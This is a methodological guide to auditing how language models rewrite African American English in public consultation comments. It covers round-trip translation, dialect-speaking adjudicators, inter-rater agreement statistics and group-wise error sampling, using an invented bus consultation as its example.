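The closest published case is REAL-AAE, the data set behind *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026, revised in October). The researchers took 17,495 tweets of at least ten words from accounts that earlier researchers had identified as African American by location and social network. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each tweet in standard English, then translated the rewrite back into AAE. Removing 16 failed outputs left 17,479 triplets of original, rewrite and reconstruction.

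They compared originals with reconstructions using BERTScore, and the mean F1 was 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The paper presents this as evidence that the translations preserved content, but the figure is weaker evidence about the rewrites than it looks:

- It compares the originals with the reconstructions. The standard English rewrites, which are what an authority would use, have no part in the calculation.
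- One model made both translations, so any rule that it gets wrong in both directions leaves the score high.
- A score of 0.95 can coexist with a serious error, because averaging over the tokens hides a lost "not".
- Some of the tweets contain little dialect. One that the paper calls recognisably AAE begins "That is why I wanna go back so badly". A tweet like that would return nearly intact whether or not the model understood AAE grammar.

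The tweets also come from a public corpus, so Gemini may have seen some of them in training. Memorization would be less of a problem with new consultation comments.

In the human check, three AAE speakers saw the original, the rewrite and the reconstruction together. They judged whether the rewrite conveyed the same meaning as the original and whether the reconstruction sounded like natural AAE. They were not asked to compare the original with the reconstruction, so their answers cannot show how often the round trip missed an error. Seeing all three texts at once may also have made some rewrites look better, since a reconstruction that restores the participant's meaning can encourage a generous reading of the rewrite.

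The paper's first version reports 83.0% agreement on meaning for 1,000 examples, and the revised version reports 91.3% for 2,000. Both figures measure agreement among the three speakers, which could include agreement that a rewrite had changed the meaning. The paper doesn't report how many rewrites they judged faithful or list the meaning errors they found, though the form had a space for saying what was lost or changed. Those comments would be the most useful part for an auditor. The 16 discarded outputs can't replace an error count, because they are only the cases that the researchers' filters removed.

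### Conditional invariance

The researchers also used the round trip for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a classifier treats AAE and standard English alike, so they checked how often it gave an original and its rewrite the same sentiment label. A mismatch might reflect the classifier's handling of dialect or a bad rewrite. To separate the two, they defined conditional Dialect Group Invariance, or cDGI:

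cDGI = P(original and rewrite get the same label | original and reconstruction get the same label)

The calculation uses only tweets whose reconstructions AAE speakers judged natural. Otherwise, some reconstructions could be closer to standard English, and the comparison would again be between two varieties. A score of 1 would mean that the classifier always gave the original and the rewrite the same label. The six models scored between 0.53 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.87 (Gemma 3). The researchers conclude that dialect alone changes the models' labels, even after allowing for translation errors.

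That conclusion is probably right in general, since in the first version the speakers said in 98% of their judgements that the rewrite had kept the tweet's sentiment. But the condition can't remove every translation error. Suppose a rewrite turns a sarcastic complaint into praise and the reconstruction happens to restore the sarcasm. The classifier labels both the original and the reconstruction "negative", so the tweet stays in the calculation. It labels the rewrite "positive", and cDGI counts the mismatch against the classifier although the rewriter caused it.

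The first version's results also show how much a label-based round trip depends on the classifier. Llama gave the original and the rewrite the same label for 46.8% of tweets, but gave all three texts the same label for only 27.8%. This means that when its labels for the original and the rewrite matched, it labelled the reconstruction differently about 41% of the time. For Gemma 3, which labelled the same reconstructions, the figure was under 1%. An auditor testing round trips would therefore flag far more comments with Llama's labels than with Gemma's.

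### Preferring standard English is not the same as misreading AAE

The paper's title comes from another experiment, in which models chose how an AAE text should continue. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The two continuations mean the same thing, so this preference doesn't show that the models misunderstood the speaker. Across the test, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation after AAE text 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the AAE one 63.4% of the time. In every model, the preference for standard English was strongest with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Yet Deas and colleagues found that models mostly interpreted double negation correctly, so a model can understand a feature that pushes it towards standard English.

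The preference matters for a round trip because a model has to write AAE in the second step. A model that leans towards standard English may return a reconstruction with little dialect in it, but a model can also exaggerate the dialect. When the researchers had AAE speakers judge models' continuations of 200 AAE posts, the speakers flagged the ordinary models' AAE as exaggerated, forced or stereotyped in 35.2% of pairs. Adjusting the models' internal activations towards AAE cut this to 5.1%. Continuing a post is a different task from translating one, but a back-translator that exaggerated in the same way would add *be* and *ain't* where the participant never used them, which could cause false alarms or hide an error.

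### What a failed or passed round trip justifies

When a comment fails, someone who knows the dialect should compare the original with the rewrite before the authority corrects the rewrite, because the error may be in the back-translation. Giving the same rewrite to several models can help locate the error. If every reconstruction describes a single late bus, the rewrite probably does too, but if only one does, the error is more likely in that back-translation.

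A pass justifies much less. Suppose, in the invented consultation, that the round trip flags half of the 192 AAE rewrites with a serious error and a quarter of the 2,208 without one. It then flags 648 rewrites, and about one in seven of them (96) contains a serious error. The other 1,752 pass, but 96 of those also contain a serious error. The error rate among rewrites that pass is therefore 5.5%, compared with 8% before the check. The authority could reasonably read those comments after the flagged ones, but recording them as verified would be misleading.

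These assumed rates might be too optimistic, and the authority can find out only by running the round trip on rewrites that dialect speakers have already judged. That test should include errors with remote-past *been* and existential *it*, where a model may make matching mistakes in both directions. The 3,600 second-language writers need a different check because they share no single dialect that a model could translate their rewrites back into.

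## Having dialect speakers judge a sample of rewrites

Adjudicators compare original comments with their rewrites and decide whether the meaning is the same. In the invented bus consultation, they read only a sample of the 40,000 comments. The audit uses their verdicts to estimate the error rate and to test all the other checks. Without these verdicts, an authority can't set a threshold for an automatic score or learn how many errors a round trip misses. If the adjudicators misread African American English (AAE), all of those results will be wrong too.

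### Trained listeners who misunderstood AAE

Professional skill with language doesn't guarantee that someone understands AAE. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters, about a third of the city's official pool. Court reporters produce the official record of what witnesses say and must reach at least 95% accuracy to be certified. They heard 83 sentences, taken from real speech and read aloud by AAE speakers. Each sentence played twice, with ten seconds of silence afterwards, and the reporters had to transcribe it and then paraphrase it in "classroom English".

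In a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld report that the transcriptions had 82.9% of the words right but only 59.5% of the sentences. One reporter transcribed "He a delivery man" as "he's Larry, man". The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) counts 2,241 transcriptions (83 sentences by each of 27 reporters) and reports that errors in 31% of them changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened.

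The paraphrases were worse, though the published figures conflict. Jones and Kalbfeld first write that the reporters failed to paraphrase accurately 77% of the time, but later in the same post they say 33% of the paraphrases were correct, which leaves 67% wrong. King and Rickford (2023), in *Language on Trial*, also give 33% correct, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) gives 67% wrong, so the 77% is probably an error.

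Black reporters did not transcribe the sentences significantly better than white ones, and they often told the researchers that they "don't speak like that". The Inquirer reports that they paraphrased better and made fewer syntax mistakes, but Jones and Kalbfeld describe weak evidence that they coped better with the accents but still struggled with the grammar. Only about seven of the 27 reporters were Black, too few to settle whether they had any advantage beyond transcription.

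### What carries over to written comments

The 31% figure should not be applied to typed comments. Someone reading "He a delivery man" cannot mishear "Larry". She can also reread the sentence and look at the ones around it, whereas the court reporters heard each sentence without its context. The researchers also chose sentences with specific features of AAE, so their set was probably harder than a random sample of comments.

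Some reporters transcribed every word correctly but still got the meaning wrong when they paraphrased, and an adjudicator could make the same mistake with a written comment. Most of the reporters had told the researchers that they understood at least some AAE, so an authority can't rely on people's own estimates of their comprehension.

Written comments can be harder to interpret than speech because they lack intonation. The Inquirer gives the example of "Don't nobody go over there", which is a command or an observation depending on how the speaker says it. Stressed *been* raises the same problem. A typed comment can also contain a dialect word that looks like a misspelling. King and Rickford describe a recorded jail call in which the speaker said "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning "I'm about to be admitted", but the police transcript had "I'm fit to be admitted". A model could make the same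 change to the typed word.

They also give an example of the remedy. A Jamaican Creole speaker told police in the United Kingdom that when he heard shots, he fell to the ground and ran. In the transcript, he dropped a gun. An interpreter who knew the Creole checked the transcript against the recording and corrected it. The interpreter needed the recording as well as knowledge of the Creole, just as an adjudicator needs the original comment.

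### Choosing the judges

The authority should look for judges who grew up with AAE or use it every day, preferably in the city where the consultation takes place. It shouldn't choose them by race, because not every Black resident speaks AAE, and someone who does may have learned to regard it as bad English and could treat a rewrite's mistake as an improvement.

Researchers have usually let people identify themselves as speakers. *Finding A Voice* (2025), a study of chatbots that use AAE, recruited university students who said they preferred the dialect in daily life, and screened them partly by asking whether they had grown up around it. *One Language, Many Gaps* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) hired 13 self-identified speakers to rewrite test questions in AAE. The researchers chose not to test the speakers' dialect, because individuals differ and a test could impose one version of AAE on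 everyone. Instead, the speakers read each other's work and changed whatever sounded unnatural.

That was a reasonable choice for people writing AAE, since a sentence can have several natural versions. But an adjudicator has to interpret what someone else wrote, and if she gets it wrong, the error count will be wrong. A short comprehension test would help, perhaps with 20 comments whose meaning several speakers have already agreed on. It should include remote-past *been* and existential *it*, which language models have misread. One white court reporter in Philadelphia paraphrased stressed *been* correctly every time, so a test can also identify good readers whom a question about background would exclude. But the test covers only the features its designers thought of, and someone who grew up with the dialect is more likely to recognise the rest.

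The judges' knowledge of the subject also matters. Lin and colleagues hired people with a background in computer science to rewrite the programming questions. For the bus consultation, the equivalent is someone who rides the buses. "They need to stop the 14 at the clinic" can be read in two ways, one of which is a request for a new stop. A passenger may know that the 14 already stops there, which makes that reading unlikely.

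Nobody should judge a rewrite they helped produce. In the study by Deas and colleagues, AAE speakers both wrote and rated standard English versions, but none rated their own. In a consultation, this rule applies to anyone who repaired a rewrite that a participant rejected, and to the staff who wrote the normalisation prompt.

### The judging protocol

1. Recruit speakers of the regional variety that the participants use, and record which variety each judge knows best.
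2. Show the judge the original alone, and ask her to say in her own words what the participant means.
3. Reveal the rewrite, and ask whether a reader of it would record the same position, facts, conditions and strength of feeling.
4. If not, have her mark the words that cause the difference, the kind of change, and whether it is minor or serious.
5. Ask about fluency in a separate question, or give that question to someone else.
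6. Allow "cannot tell" as an answer at every step, with a reason.
7. Have a second judge do all of this without seeing the first judge's answers.
8. Resolve disagreements by discussion, or by asking the participant.

Having judges paraphrase the original comment before they see the rewrite takes time, but it is the most useful step. A judge who sees "The 14 bus was late when I had work" beside the original may accept it because it is fluent and nearly every word matches. If she has already written "her bus is always late on work days", she can compare the rewrite with that. The paraphrase also shows the auditor whether the judge understood the comment. The court reporters' transcriptions alone would not have shown how little some of them had understood.

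Asking judges to paraphrase comments in standard English may test their writing rather than their understanding. A judge may understand a comment perfectly but not be comfortable writing standard English. She could record her paraphrase aloud or use African American English, as long as her version settles the same points, such as how often the bus is late.

Any fluent reader of standard English can rate a rewrite's fluency without seeing the original. The dialect-speaking adjudicators can then spend their time judging whether the rewrite keeps the author's meaning, which only they can do.

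The form's wording needs testing with the people who will use it. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) dropped an established scale for rating similarity of meaning because people in its pilot studies interpreted words such as "details" and "topics" very differently. Asking whether the rewrite "keeps the important details" would risk the same confusion, so a narrower question such as "Would you record the same condition?" is better.

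The wording of the judging form can also distress speakers. For *VALUE* (2022), AAE speakers from the Black community in Atlanta worked with researchers to check sentences that a program had converted into AAE. The term "acceptability", which linguists use routinely, distressed them because it recalled a long history of people calling their speech improper. They also preferred to see the AAE version above the standard one. An authority can easily copy that layout, and it should keep "correct English" and "proper English" off the form.

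A judge may answer "cannot tell" because she doesn't know an expression, in which case another judge may know it. She may also know the dialect but find two possible meanings in the comment, and then only the participant can say which was meant. The form in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* has an option for originals that a reader cannot reliably understand, for example because context is missing. Without such an option, judges have to guess, and the results don't distinguish guesses from confident verdicts.

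Discussion settles many disagreements quickly, because often one judge has just overlooked a word. It can also produce false agreement if the more confident judge wins, so the auditor should keep the first verdicts and calculate agreement from those. If the judges still disagree after discussion, the authority can ask the participant a question that doesn't favor either reading. If it can't reach her, the verdict should be "unclear".

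### What earlier studies asked their judges

Two sets of published instructions are useful models, and both need changes before an audit can adopt them.

For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020), Groenwold, Ou and colleagues had workers on a crowdsourcing site rewrite 2,019 AAE tweets in standard English. They chose workers who were in the United States and had a good record on the site, but did not select for knowledge of the dialect. They told workers to preserve the intent and structure of each tweet, keep most swear words, expand abbreviations such as "lol", and remove emoticons.

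The rule to remove emoticons made some sense for tweets that the researchers wanted to run through sentiment software, but in a consultation it could cause serious errors. Their example ends with a woman going "to bed alone tonight:(", and the model answer drops the sad face. In an invented bus comment, "Love the new timetable :/", the rule would leave only praise, though the participant was probably complaining. The instructions also suggest translating "lol" as "That's funny", but someone who writes "y'all moved my stop again lol" isn't amused. If normalisation removes emoticons, adjudicators still need to see them in the original and count any resulting change of meaning.

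The researchers asked people who identified as native AAE speakers or as code-switchers, able to switch between varieties, whether the two versions of a tweet meant the same thing. Native speakers accepted 90% of 156 randomly chosen pairs, and code-switchers accepted 95%. The implied error rates are 10% and 5%, so the choice of judges could double the number of errors that an audit reports. The question also allowed only yes or no, so the answers don't show how many of the rejected rewrites reversed the author's position and how many lost some of the tone.

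Dimakis and colleagues had their judges score the Greek proverbs for form and meaning separately, but their definition of meaning included style. A rewrite could therefore score lower on meaning for losing a proverb's style, which an audit should record separately. The judges also picked the best of four rewrites, which helps in choosing a system but can't show whether the chosen rewrite is good enough.

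The judges told the researchers that the main failures involved dialect words with no related word in standard Greek. An average score would not have shown this, so an audit form should have room for such remarks.

Other studies that mention "human evaluation by AAE speakers" did not ask about meaning directly. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers ranked AAE versions of 100 sentences by fluency, coherence, understandability and overall quality. A version that reversed the original's meaning could do well on all four. Deas and colleagues did ask about meaning, but they also had judges guess whether a person or a model had written the text. An audit should leave out this guess, because it draws attention to style and may make judges harsher on text that sounds machine-written.

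### Measuring agreement when errors are rare

If two judges often disagree about which rewrites are wrong, the measured error rate depends on which judges the authority hired. The usual ways of reporting agreement can hide this disagreement, because most rewrites are faithful and judges easily agree on those.

Suppose two judges each read the same 100 AAE pairs from the invented consultation. Both call 90 pairs "faithful" and both find a serious error in 2. Each also finds an error in 4 pairs where the other finds none. The right-hand column shows the case where they never agree on an error.

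| | Judges share two errors (invented) | Judges share no errors (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Both say faithful | 90 | 92 |
| Both say serious error | 2 | 0 |
| Only one says serious error | 4 + 4 | 4 + 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Agreement on errors | 33% | 0% |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judges gave the same verdict, (90 + 2) / 100. It is high in both columns because most rewrites are faithful. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports 91.3% agreement, which has the same weakness.

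Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each judge in the left-hand column labels 6% of the pairs "error" and 94% "faithful". If both judges assigned these labels at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872 of the pairs. The observed agreement of 0.92 is only slightly higher, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

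Many researchers dislike that a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when one verdict is very common, even though the judges agree on nearly everything. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which uses the same formula but estimates expected agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of pairs that the judges call errors. Gwet reasoned that judges guess only on difficult items, and that a lopsided split suggests few items are difficult. Here p is 0.06, so expected agreement is only 0.1128 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91.

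The audit is meant to find errors, and a high AC1 alone doesn't show that the judges agree on which rewrites contain them. AC1 is a fair measure of how consistently the judges classify the sample as a whole, but it is still 0.91 in the right-hand column, where the two judges found no errors in common.

Agreement on errors is more directly relevant to the auditor's question. It is twice the number of errors both judges found, divided by the total number of error verdicts from both judges: (2 × 2) / (6 + 6), or 33%. When one judge finds a serious error, the chance that the other found it too is one in three. The same calculation for "faithful" gives 96%. For each speaker group, an audit should publish both percentages and the four counts behind them. Adding kappa would help readers compare the results with other studies.

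With so few errors, even the right measure is unreliable. If one judge had also marked just one of the errors that only the other had found, agreement on errors would have risen from 33% to 46%. An auditor who wants a reliable figure needs more faulty pairs, and can add some that automatic checks have flagged, as long as those are left out of the estimate of the overall error rate.

The estimate also depends on how the judges' disagreements are counted. It is 2% if only the errors that both judges found are counted, and 10% if every error that either found is counted. Across all 2,400 AAE comments, that would mean 48 or 240 serious errors. The authority therefore has to resolve the eight disputed pairs before it reports anything. If discussion confirms errors in six of them, the total is eight, and each judge's own count of six was too low. The 90 pairs that both judges passed may still contain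 errors that both missed, so a third judge should reread some of them.

When judges give scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares how much scores differ between items with how much judges differ on the same item. For their best system, Dimakis and colleagues report an ICC of 0.884 for form and 0.783 for meaning, both within the range conventionally considered good (0.75 to 0.9). Their statistics imply that the judges scored 27 proverbs.

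These figures are for the average of three judges' scores. The usual conversion to a single judge is ICC / (3 − 2 × ICC), which reduces 0.783 to about 0.55. An authority that copied the method but used only one judge per comment would therefore get much less reliable scores. The ICC can also fall as rewrites improve, because an average near 5 leaves little room for items to differ. For serious errors, which either occur or don't, the counts in the table are easier to interpret.

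### Where the judges' knowledge runs out

Two adjudicators can agree completely and still be wrong about what the participant meant, because they judge how a competent reader would understand the words. That is enough to show that "was late" is a wrong rewrite of "be late", but not to establish what a participant meant by a comment such as "I been riding the 14", which competent readers may understand in different ways.

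AAE also varies by region and age. The Philadelphia study used speakers from that city, Harlem and Jersey City, and Taylor Jones suggested to the Inquirer that some Black court reporters may have heard forms from outside their own speech community. A panel of students, like the one in *Finding A Voice*, could have the same problem with comments from retired bus passengers. They might miss an older expression, and older judges might misread new slang. In the Greek study, two judges spoke Cretan and one spoke Northern Greek, but none was a native speaker of Pontic, a variety very different from the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their judges may have missed subtle meanings in dialects they didn't know. Recording each judge's region and age group lets the auditor see whether disagreements are related to either, and pairing judges of different ages makes gaps in their knowledge easier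 to notice.

The other limit is the number of people available. *Finding A Voice* had 12 evaluators for its text chatbots and 8 for its spoken ones. Suppose the transport authority finds five suitable judges and has two of them read each of 500 pairs, at three minutes a reading. That is 50 hours of work, or 10 hours each. Each judge reads 200 pairs, so one person's mistaken idea about a feature can affect two-fifths of the sample. Rotating which judges work together helps, because a judge who regularly disagrees with all four colleagues will stand out. She may still be right, particularly if she is the only one who knows an expression.

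The work can be unpleasant as well as long. The speakers who took part in *VALUE* found some of the test sentences highly offensive, and a public consultation may also attract racist comments. Judges need a warning, permission to skip a comment and the right to stop. They also need proper pay, because otherwise a small group of AAE speakers would be doing underpaid work to fix a system's errors with their own dialect. Dimakis and colleagues relied on volunteers. Lin and colleagues paid more than the US federal minimum wage, but that is a low standard for work that an official cannot do.

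## Sampling and reporting errors by speaker group

Adjudicators can read only a few hundred of the 40,000 pairs in the invented bus consultation, so the audit's results depend on which pairs the authority gives them. If it picks pairs at random and publishes one error rate, that rate will be about 1.7%, and readers will not learn that the rate for comments in African American English (AAE) is 8%.

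A single rate can also make a worse prompt look better. Suppose a new prompt halves the largest group's error rate to 0.5% but raises the AAE rate to 10%. The total falls from 676 serious errors to 554, and the overall rate from 1.7% to 1.4%. But AAE writers, who were eight times as likely as the largest group to have their views misrecorded, are now 20 times as likely.

Splitting the results of a simple random sample by group doesn't solve the problem. A sample of 400 contains about 24 AAE comments, of which about two would be expected to have serious errors. The chance that none of the 24 has a serious error is 0.92^24, or about 13.5%, so about one audit in seven would find no serious errors in the AAE rewrites. An audit that found the expected two would show only that the AAE rate is probably between 2% and 26%.

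### When errors depend on who is writing

If a model's mistakes were spread randomly across all comments, an official could still compare routes or neighbourhoods fairly well. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) contrasts random error with systematic error, which pushes results in a consistent direction. Its examples of systematic error include a model that does worse on particular linguistic styles.

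Suppose 400 people in the bus consultation complain about the 14, and 300 of them write in AAE. At the invented rates, about 25 of the 400 rewrites contain a serious error. If 400 people from the largest group complain about the 22, about 4 of their rewrites contain one. When the errors turn recurring problems into single incidents, the 14 looks more reliable than its passengers say, while the 22's apparent reliability hardly changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that errors linked to characteristics of the data can exaggerate or reverse a relationship an analyst is trying to measure.

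Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that language models' coding errors were related to speakers' characteristics in interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. Ashwin and colleagues' 2023 preprint describes 2,407 interviews about parents' hopes for their eldest child, 789 of which trained sociologists had coded by hand. The researchers gave three language models the same coding instructions and examples. For each of 19 codes, they tested whether a model's errors were related to the interviewee's refugee status, sex, education, income and other characteristics.

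ChatGPT assigned 90.9% of the labels correctly, but for many of the codes its errors were related to speakers' characteristics, and some conclusions drawn from its labels were wrong. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children, but ChatGPT's labels did not show this difference. Its labels also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' coding did not support. When the researchers trained small classifiers on the hand-coded interviews, they found errors related to speakers' characteristics on only one code, about what chance would produce in 19 tests.

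The preprint tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, which are far behind current models, so its error rates are weak evidence about a system an authority would buy now. The models also received machine translations into English, which may have caused some of the errors. But the method works for any model and can also be applied to rewrites. An auditor can use it to check whether serious errors are related to speaker group, even when the overall error rate is low.

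### Deciding which comments belong to a group

Before counting errors by group, the authority has to decide which comments are in AAE. That depends on the text as well as the person, because someone who speaks AAE at home may write to a public body in standard English, and the model then has no dialect to misread.

**Self-description.** The form can ask participants which varieties of English they use. This leaves the decision to them, and they can see why the authority wants to know. But some won't recognise the name "African American English", and others have learned to think of their speech as bad English and won't say they use it. Many will skip the question, so the results need a "not stated" row. Asking about the comment itself ("Did you write this the way you talk with family or friends?") helps, because a general question about speech would also count AAE speakers who wrote in standard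 English.

**Features in the text.** A program can search for habitual *be*, *ain't* and multiple negatives. The search is easy to run, and anyone can inspect its rules. However, *ain't* and multiple negatives are common in other varieties. The search would also miss "It's no bench at Grant Street", because many standard English sentences begin with "it's". Remote-past *been* is hard to find because standard English uses "been" too. Deas and colleagues found that models misread both features, so a group based on a simple search could leave out many of the comments most likely to be rewritten incorrectly.

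A trained classifier can use combinations of words and grammar that a short list of rules would miss. Its mistakes depend on its training data, so one trained on tweets may do poorly on consultation comments. When a group is small, even a fairly accurate classifier can wrongly assign many comments to it. Suppose it recognises 80% of the 2,400 AAE comments and wrongly labels 5% of the other 37,600 as AAE. Its "AAE" group would contain 1,920 comments in AAE and 1,880 that are not. The serious error rate in that group would be about 4.7%, so the audit would greatly understate how often the model misreads AAE.

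Many public bodies already collect ethnicity, but using it as a substitute for dialect dilutes the result in the same way. Suppose 8,000 participants describe themselves as Black, 2,000 of them write their comments in AAE, and the other 6,000 use standard English, with the largest group's 1% error rate. The group's overall rate is 2.75%, about a third of the true rate for AAE. The ethnic category also leaves out the 400 AAE writers who described themselves differently or skipped the question. Ethnicity is worth reporting if the authority wants to know whether Black participants are worse served overall, but it can't show how well the model handles their dialect.

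The AAE speakers who are already reading the originals will usually be the most accurate judges of which comments are in AAE. They can't classify 40,000 comments, but a rough classifier can help the authority find enough AAE comments for them to review. If they screened 600 of the 3,800 comments that the invented classifier labelled as AAE, they would find about 300 that were in AAE. The authority should also have them screen some comments the classifier did not select, because those include the 480 AAE comments it missed. This search is slow, since a random 600 of the unselected comments would contain only about eight in AAE. The authority should therefore report that the error rate mostly describes AAE that the classifier can recognise.

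Each method also poses a privacy risk. A participant who answers a question about her dialect has at least chosen to disclose it, but when a program labels her comment as AAE, the authority creates a record that suggests her race, possibly without her knowledge. Such a record could harm her if it leaked with her name, particularly in a consultation about policing or immigration. The authority should tell participants about the labelling, keep the labels apart from names and addresses, and delete them after the audit. Only the auditors should have access to the labels, because the people who decide how to respond to comments don't need them.

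### Sampling more heavily from small groups

The simplest way to measure errors in a small group is to oversample it, which means judging more of its comments than its share of the total would suggest. The calculations below assume that the authority knows each comment's group and randomly picks 300 pairs of original and rewritten comments from each of the three groups. Adjudicators who know the relevant variety then judge whether each rewrite keeps the meaning of the original.

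At the invented rates, they would find about 24 serious errors in the AAE sample, 12 in the second-language sample and 3 in the sample from the largest group. That makes 39 errors in 900 pairs, or 4.3%. This is far too high as an overall rate, because AAE comments make up a third of the sample but only 6% of the consultation. To correct for this, the authority weights each group's rate by its share of all comments:

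0.06 × 8% + 0.09 × 4% + 0.85 × 1% = 1.69%

Each AAE pair in the sample represents 8 comments, while each pair from the largest group represents about 113, so one more error in the largest group's sample would raise the estimated total number of errors by about 113. Oversampling makes the overall rate less certain but gives a much better estimate of the AAE rate. A simple random sample of 900 would probably place the overall rate between 1.0% and 2.7%, but it would contain only 54 AAE comments, and the range for the AAE rate would be about 3% to 18%. With 300 pairs from each group, the overall range widens to 1.1%–3.3%, and the AAE range narrows to 5.4%–11.6%.

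Oversampling is useful even if the groups have the same error rate, because nobody knows that in advance. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) instead presents a method that directs human labelling to where a model makes more mistakes, which can beat uniform sampling only if the error rates differ. In one of its three datasets, the model disagreed with 38% of the labels given by Black evaluators and with 23% to 30% of those given by other ethnic groups. The other two datasets showed no difference. These groups labelled the texts but did not write them, so the figures are not evidence about dialect.

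### Putting a range on each error rate

The ranges above are 95% confidence intervals. If many auditors drew samples in the same way and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. The familiar formula, which puts the same margin on each side of the measured rate, works badly when errors are rare. For 3 errors in 300 pairs, it gives an interval from −0.1% to 2.1%, even though an error rate can't be negative.

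The Wilson interval avoids this. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of pairs judged and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²) / (1 + z² / n)

For 24 errors in 300 pairs, p is 0.08, the centre is 0.085 and the margin is 0.031. The interval therefore runs from 5.4% to 11.6%. Its centre is a little above the measured 8%, because in a sample with few errors the true rate has more room to be higher than to be lower. (The sample is an eighth of all AAE comments, so the interval is slightly wider than it needs to be.)

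The next table shows how the interval narrows as the sample grows. The last column assumes two three-minute readings of each pair.

| AAE pairs judged (invented) | Serious errors found | 95% interval | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 2.2% to 25.0% | 2.5 hours |
| 50 | 4 | 3.2% to 18.8% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 24 | 5.4% to 11.6% | 30 hours |
| 600 | 48 | 6.1% to 10.4% | 60 hours |

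Checking 300 pairs instead of 25 makes the result far more useful. Checking another 300 doubles the reading but narrows the interval by less than 2 percentage points, so 300 is a sensible target for most consultations. An authority comparing two prompts with similar error rates would need more.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They do not account for adjudicators misreading the dialect or for comments assigned to the wrong speaker group, and a larger sample would not fix either problem.

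### Finding no errors

If the adjudicators find no serious errors in a group, the report should give the highest error rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no serious errors in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for confidence levels other than 95%. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

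With no errors in 300 pairs, the true rate is probably below 1% by the rule of three. If a simple random sample of 400 includes only 24 AAE comments, that is a little too few for the rule, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 12% when none of them has an error. An authority's data would therefore not support a claim that its system worked well for AAE, and at the hypothetical error rate of 8% the claim would be false.

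*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells researchers to ask how thorough the search was, and auditors should ask this too. Adjudicators who don't recognise remote-past *been* can read 300 pairs and find no errors with it. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of about 1% for the rate of these errors, even if the adjudicators had missed many of them.

### Measuring the gap between groups

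Readers will want to know whether the model does worse on one group than another, so the audit should also give an interval for the difference. In the invented sample, the error rate for AAE is 7 percentage points higher than for the largest group. Robert Newcombe's method combines the two groups' Wilson intervals into an interval for the difference, here 3.8 to 10.7 points. The model almost certainly does worse on AAE, but the size of the difference is less clear.

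The sample gives weak evidence that the two groups' error rates differ, since Newcombe's interval for the gap runs from 0.2 to 8.0 points, just above zero. Comparing the groups' separate intervals by eye can hide this difference because they overlap, at 5.4% to 11.6% for AAE and 2.3% to 6.9% for second-language writers.

Ratios are easier to grasp than percentage points, but they are much less stable when one group has few errors. In the invented consultation, "eight times as likely" is exact because the true rates are fixed. An auditor with only the sample would divide 24 errors by 3 to get eight, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 26. One more error in the largest group's sample would cut the estimate to six.

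An authority that compares many groups will also find some gaps by chance. A common safeguard is to divide the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by the number of comparisons. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* does this for 21 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.2%. However, a lower threshold also makes real gaps easier to miss. It is better to choose in advance a few groups whose language is likely to be misread, and test those.

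### When a group is too small for a percentage

Suppose 40 comments in the largest group turn out to be in Jamaican Creole. If the authority left them there, nobody would know whether the model could read them, and even if the model got every one wrong, the group's error rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Because there are only 40 comments, adjudicators who know the Creole can judge them all, which eliminates sampling error. If they find serious errors in two, the report can give the count as "2 of 40" and the authority can correct both comments. The count describes this consultation well but is a weak guide to the next one, since the interval around 2 in 40 runs from about 1% to 17%.

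If the authority can judge only some of a small group's comments, it should print the number judged, the number of errors and the interval, rather than a percentage alone. Fifty judged pairs is a reasonable minimum for printing a percentage, though any cut-off is partly arbitrary. In a group of five or six people, even a count could reveal whose comment was rewritten wrongly, so the report can say that auditors checked the comments and corrected any errors, without giving numbers.

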